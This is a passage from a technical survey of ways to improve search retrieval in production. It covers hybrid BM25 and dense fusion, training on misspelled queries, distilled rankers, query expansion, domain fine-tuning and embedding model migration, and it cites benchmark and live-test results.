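A busy service would still get useless alarms. With a million queries a week, a group that grew from 2% of traffic to 2.07% would exceed the higher threshold. The rule should also require a change large enough to matter, such as 0.01 in the expected average score. If the retriever scores 0.3 lower on that group than on the rest, the group's share would have to grow by about three percentage points to trigger an alarm. Student aid queries might grow that much every August, so the team should also compare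 each week with the same week a year earlier.

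## Ways to improve retrieval under production conditions

Tests on rare queries or alerts for distribution shift can show that a retriever is failing on some queries, but the fix depends on the cause. Keyword matching may find a missed page about a rare name, but it can't help when the extraction software has dropped the table a query needs.

### Word matching for names and part numbers

*Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval* (Wei, Han and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a drug company employee who searches internal documents for the product code PHX-121. A general-purpose embedding model wasn't trained on the code, so it builds a vector from fragments such as "PH" and "121", and PHX-122 may get nearly the same vector. BM25 avoids this problem because it matches exact terms and gives rare ones more weight. If five of a million documents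 contain "PHX-121" and 200,000 contain "dosage", a common version of the idf formula gives the code a weight of 12.1 and "dosage" a weight of 1.6. BM25 will then rank those five documents first for the query "PHX-121 dosage", as long as the index stores the code as a single word.

A hybrid system can lose this advantage when it merges the two lists, because reciprocal rank fusion favours documents that both retrievers return. With c = 60, even a document ranked 61st on both lists scores higher than one that BM25 ranks first and the dense retriever misses.

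*The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) measured how often merging does harm on seven BEIR datasets. It compared reciprocal rank fusion with interpolation, which rescales each retriever's scores to a range of 0 to 1, then adds 70% of the dense score to 30% of the BM25 score. The table shows nDCG@10 with a small embedding model, BGE-small.

| Dataset | BM25 | Dense | Reciprocal rank fusion | Interpolation |
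|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
| FiQA | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| NFCorpus | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| ArguAna | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 |
| SciDocs | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 |
| Quora | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.900 |

Reciprocal rank fusion, the default in much search software, scores below dense retrieval alone on five of the seven datasets. It helps only where the two retrievers it combines are about equally good. Interpolation beats dense retrieval on all seven datasets, although it lowers scores on 8–21% of queries.

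In every dataset, at most 7% of queries have an answer in BM25's top ten but not in dense retrieval's. Interpolating the two methods gives a lower score than BM25 alone on 87–95% of these queries, which Chauhan and Agarwal count as a loss. But for a team choosing between dense and hybrid retrieval, the baseline is dense retrieval, which scores zero on these queries, so merging can only help. A good reranker also makes the choice matter less. After a cross-encoder reordered the top 30 candidates, the dense and interpolated versions scored within 0.011 of each other, except where BM25 and dense retrieval were evenly matched.

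The best evidence from live traffic comes from services that started with word matching and added embeddings. *Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (Aggarwal, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a worldwide A/B test in which the share of searches that led to a play or similar action rose by 2.28%. The rise was 7.93% for rare queries, 0.89% for mid-frequency ones and 0.14% for common ones. These figures imply that rare queries supplied more than two-thirds of the gain. Searches with no results fell by 86%.

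*Retail Product Search* (Sonagara, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain at Target, where adding dense retrieval raised click-through by 0.97% and order conversion by 0.98%, and roughly halved searches with no results. Target merges the two lists of results by weighted interleaving, which did better than reciprocal rank fusion in live tests. Reciprocal rank fusion favors products that appear in both lists, and few of Target's do. *WeSearch* (2026) reports that at WeChat, a new model-based retriever running alongside one word-matching branch raised click-through by 0.27–0.61% overall and by 1.10% on long queries.

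None of these comparisons tests a system that has a strong dense retriever with and without word matching, so they don't show how many searches for names and part numbers succeed only because of BM25. An older result suggests that the number can be small. Hofstätter and colleagues found that a dense retriever trained on MS MARCO beat BM25 on that dataset even for queries with very rare words. In only 0.97% of 49,000 queries, BM25 ranked the labelled passage first and the dense retriever left it out of its top ten. In most of those cases, the dense retriever's first result was relevant anyway. A company's internal product codes are a harder test, since no public training set contains them.

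Hybrid retrieval requires a second index, more memory and more time per query. *Balancing the Blend* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found on 11 datasets that one weak retriever can make the merged results worse, so a team should test each retriever alone before combining them.

### Training on misspelled queries

Apple's engineers found that most music searches with poor results had failed to retrieve the right item at all, often because of a misspelling. For example, a search for "gnarly by cat's eye" returned nothing because the group's name is spelled KATSEYE.

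Researchers working on music search trained an embedding model on real queries paired with the items people went on to play, and replaced words in 20% of the queries with sound-alikes such as "payfone" for "payphone". A second training task paired failed queries with the rewording that succeeded in the same session. They also kept only a fifth of the queries that exactly matched a title or artist, because a model trained on all of them learned little beyond word matching.

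Aggarwal and colleagues also used misspelled queries to set the balance between the two retrievers. They weighted the embedding score so that a misspelled query's combined score came close to the word-matching score of its corrected version. They then rescaled the combined scores to the old distribution so that they could keep the existing rankers without retraining.

The live test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling misspellings. That share may be modest for ordinary web search, since typos probably lower a good embedding model's average score by only 1–2%. Typos probably do more harm in searches for songs and bands, because the misspelled word is often the only clue to what the user wants.

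### A small ranker for long-tail queries

Search engines can't rely on past clicks to rank results for rare queries. A large language model can judge relevance without clicks, but it is too slow to run on every search. Distillation avoids this delay by training a small model to imitate the large one's judgements.

*RRADistill* (2024) describes the best-documented case, though it is a little old: a ranker for Naver, South Korea's leading search engine. Choi, Lee and colleagues sampled 7,000 long, complex and infrequent queries from Naver's logs and retrieved 50 documents for each. A preliminary ranker picked the top ten and bottom ten, and Naver's language model, HyperCLOVA X, ranked those 20 by relevance.

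The model often left documents out of its answer. Choi and colleagues noticed that these were mostly irrelevant and used them as wrong answers in training, whereas earlier researchers had treated the omissions as a fault. Without these documents in training, the small ranker's nDCG@5 on Naver queries fell from 0.655 to 0.617. An extra layer during training also made the ranker give more weight to the document words closest to the query's words. The engineers could remove the layer afterwards with almost no loss of quality.

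In a seven-day live test on long-tail queries, the new ranker raised click-through by 5.63% and the time people spent on results by 7.97%. Human raters compared results for 2,000 queries without knowing which ranker had produced them. They scored the new ranker's results only 1.41% higher on average, but its top-ranked documents 6.95% higher.

The offline results are weaker evidence. Choi and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data from HyperCLOVA X as their Naver test set, so the ranker's nDCG@10 of 0.776 on that set measures how well it imitates HyperCLOVA X. On Korean translations of public test sets, the ranker didn't consistently beat MonoBERT, an older design trained on the same labels. It scored 0.607 to MonoBERT's 0.600 on MS MARCO, but 0.536 to MonoBERT's 0.560 on queries from TREC's 2020 deep learning track.

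The live test doesn't show how the ranker would affect results for common queries. A service could avoid the risk of making them worse by leaving those queries to the click-based system. The ranker only reorders pages that the first stage retrieved, so it can't recover any that stage missed.

### Rewriting queries

A language model can also rewrite the query before the search. HyDE, for example, has the model write an imaginary answer and searches with that. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (Weller, Lo and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 ways of expanding queries or documents on 24 retrieval models. Expansion generally helped weak models and hurt strong ones. The table shows each model's nDCG@10 (0 to 100) without expansion and the change with HyDE.

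| Test | DPR | Contriever, fine-tuned | MonoT5-3B (a reranker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 deep learning | 38.4, +18.8 | 62.3, +9.3 | 71.7, −4.0 |
| FiQA | 14.4, +3.6 | 29.6, −0.3 | 45.9, −14.7 |
| Clinical trials | 16.4, +0.3 | 26.7, +2.1 | 25.8, +4.2 |
| Tip of the tongue | 13.4, +3.0 | 38.3, −9.4 | 39.5, −26.8 |

Adding text generated by a language model to a query gives a weak retriever useful vocabulary, but it makes it harder for a strong retriever, which could already match the original query, to separate the best documents from merely similar ones. For an obscure subject, the generated text may also be misleading. If the model makes up a birthplace for Arve Furset, the search will favour pages about the wrong town.

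Expansion helps every model on very long queries, the exception Weller and colleagues describe, only if one picks the best technique for each model and test. These queries are the last two tests in the table. On tip-of-the-tongue queries, HyDE cut MonoT5-3B's score by two-thirds, while a technique that adds terms from the first few search results raised the score by 6.4 points.

These experiments used GPT-3.5, and better language models may do less harm, but a small recent test still found no benefit. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes a research agent that searched an index of 922 million text chunks. On 15 development topics, it scored 2.333 out of 3 with plain hybrid retrieval and 2.267 with HyDE-style instructions. Fifteen topics are too few to distinguish scores this close, but the team had no reason to generate the extra text and used plain hybrid retrieval in some of its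 entries.

Query rewriting adds a language model call to each search, so it makes most sense as a fallback for queries that ordinary search fails on, as in the Danish encyclopedia's cascade.

### Cleaner documents and passages with context

The most direct way to deal with noisy documents is to extract their text better, and a team can choose an extractor by running its own queries over the output of several. The choice matters because four of the seven cleaning programs in the *Web2Text* experiment made retrieval worse. A service could also keep text from more than one extractor, but its index would be larger and contain more duplicates.

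Software usually finds near-duplicates by comparing short runs of words. If two 500-word pages differ by one word, each has 496 five-word runs, and they share 491 of them. The shared runs make up 98% of the distinct runs across both pages, well above any likely threshold for duplicates. But this year's OSAP page may differ from last year's only in an income limit, so a filter that keeps the first copy it processes could delete the current rules. Quality filters can also delete the only page on an obscure subject.

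A team can also train the retriever to handle documents with missing fields. Target randomly drops fields such as brand or category from product descriptions during training so that the model learns to match products with incomplete records.

To handle passages that make little sense alone, Perplexity's contextual models use late chunking, which means they process the whole document before averaging the token vectors within each passage. Eslami and colleagues trained these models to pick the right passage from among those in the same document and in other documents in the batch, which keeps neighbouring passages distinct. They also trained the models to match queries with whole documents.

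The smaller contextual model averages 76.5 on the ConTEB benchmark, against 55.3 for the ordinary version. Its score rises from 29.3 to 71.4 on questions about football but falls from 63.4 to 56.2 on questions about COVID-19, where the larger model loses only 1.6 points. Context can evidently make some passages harder to retrieve. It also makes updates take more computation, because changing one paragraph can change the vector of every passage in the document. ConTEB is a public benchmark, so these gains still need to be tested on real traffic.

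### Fine-tuning on a service's own documents

A company whose documents are full of internal jargon can adapt an embedding model to them, but it rarely has labelled queries to train on. Wei, Han and Yang's BMEmbed trains the model on BM25 rankings instead. A language model extracts events from the company's documents and writes queries about them, and BM25 ranks the passages for each query. BMEmbed then splits each ranking into bands, takes one passage from each band, and trains the embedding model to distribute its similarity scores across these passages roughly as BM25 does.

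The tests used three public datasets, all newer than the embedding models, as stand-ins for private ones. The table shows the percentage of queries for which retrieval with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 embedding model returned a correct passage in the top ten results.

| Method | Financial news | Financial reports | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.0 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Original embedding model | 76.5 | 53.8 | 23.1 |
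| Ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic data | 74.7 | 58.4 | 25.5 |
| BMEmbed | 83.1 | 57.0 | 28.5 |
| Original model + BM25 | 82.0 | 63.5 | 24.8 |
| BMEmbed + BM25 | 84.4 | 64.5 | 28.5 |

BMEmbed improved the original model on all three datasets, including the legal documents, where BM25 itself did badly. This may be because a poor ranking still contains some useful information about which words matter. Wei and colleagues write that the tuned models consistently beat BM25, but this tuned model didn't on the financial reports. Merging BM25 with the untuned model worked far better there than tuning, and it is worth trying first because it needs no training.

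Training took about an hour and a half on four consumer graphics cards. Having GPT-4o process the documents was an additional cost. These retrieval results cover only the collections the models adapted to, so they don't show whether the models got worse at ordinary questions.

Synthetic training data can also do harm. In the table, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on financial news. Apple's engineers left out one supplementary data source at a time. Leaving out the pairs written by a language model helped most, raising the share of queries with the right item in the top ten from 0.36 to 0.41. FormBench's fine-tuned models improved greatly with synthetic queries, but the test queries were synthetic too.

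### Fresh indexes and retraining

When documents change but the model stays the same, a service only has to embed the new and changed ones. Apple Music's catalogue grows by hundreds of thousands of tracks a day, so Apple rebuilds its vector index every few hours and skips items whose underlying data hasn't changed. Refreshing an index handles corpus shift but only part of relevance shift. After Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, a refresh would have added pages about him to a web index, but old pages that call Francis the current pope would have stayed there until someone edited or removed them.

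If the queries have changed, the team may need to retrain on recent traffic. Recent logs consist largely of common queries, so Target groups its training queries into common, middling and rare bands and represents each band proportionally. Further training can make a model worse at things it used to do well (catastrophic forgetting), because the same weights handle old and new queries and training on new data alone does not preserve the old behaviour. The usual precautions are to mix older queries into the training data and to keep an older test set.

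An experiment on MS MARCO by Hofstätter and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the problem, although they trained new models instead of updating existing ones. They sorted the training queries into 2,000 topics, then trained one retriever on a tenth of the topics and another on a tenth of the queries spread over all topics. The specialised retriever had a higher MRR@10 on its own topics (0.321 versus 0.310) but a lower one over all test queries (0.298 versus 0.315).

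A third retriever, trained on the other nine-tenths of the topics, scored 0.334 on the topics it had never seen, almost as high as the 0.338 of a retriever trained on all the topics. A few new topics may therefore not justify retraining. However, all these queries are short Bing questions, and a change in the kind of query, such as a large increase in long descriptions, could matter much more.

### Changing the embedding model

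The numbers in a vector have meaning only within the model that produced them. Two models may both produce 768 numbers per text, but the twelfth number in one is unrelated to the twelfth in the other. A service that switches models therefore has to embed its whole corpus again. It also has to do this after retraining its existing model, unless it retrains only the part that encodes queries. Teams normally build a second index beside the old one and then switch. For hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days of processor time and temporarily doubles storage.

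*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposes translating new query vectors into the old model's space so that the old index can stay in use. The adapter learns the translation from 20,000 documents that both models have encoded. Its simplest form is a rotation, and the adapter adds less than ten microseconds per query. Vejendla reports that adapters recover 95–99% of the new model's recall on text.

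That figure counts the new model's own nearest neighbours as the right answers, and the test queries were documents, not questions people had asked. Without any translation, new queries still found 65% of the right neighbours on a news dataset, which is hard to explain because vectors from two separately trained models should agree hardly more often than chance.

*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used relevance labels instead and got far worse results. On a million MS MARCO passages, moving from the small model MiniLM to bge-base raises Recall@10 from 0.8335 to 0.8805. An adapter that keeps less than 94.7% of the new model's recall is therefore worse than staying with the old model. The rotation kept 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of adapter kept 64%. An adapter beat the old model only in an upgrade between two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and the margin was too small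 to matter.

A more promising approach uses the old index to pick candidates. For each query, the old index supplies perhaps 50 documents. The new model encodes any it hasn't yet processed and reranks them all, while the service works through the rest of the corpus in the background. If K is the number of candidates, N the number of documents and m the number of queries so far, the expected share of the corpus that these searches have forced the service to encode is at most

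1 − (1 − K/N)^m

With 50 candidates per query, a million documents and about 7,000 queries, the limit on the share of documents retrieved as candidates is 29.5%. The measured shares were lower, at 25–27%, because some documents turn up for many queries. In the MiniLM upgrade, recall during the changeover was within 0.0023 of the new model's, while waiting for the full rebuild would have left recall 0.047 below the new model's.

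Zhao and colleagues stress that this only postpones the work, since the service must encode every document before it can retire the old index. Encoding during a search also makes the user wait. Rare queries may benefit last, because if the old model doesn't place the page about Arve Furset among its 50 candidates, the new model can't find it until the background process encodes it.

Some model upgrades aren't worth the work. In three of the 13 main comparisons, the old and new models' recall differed by no more than about 0.001. The comparisons replayed benchmark queries rather than live traffic, and results from a million passages didn't always hold for the full 8.8 million. A team therefore needs to compare the two models on an index as large as the one it will serve.
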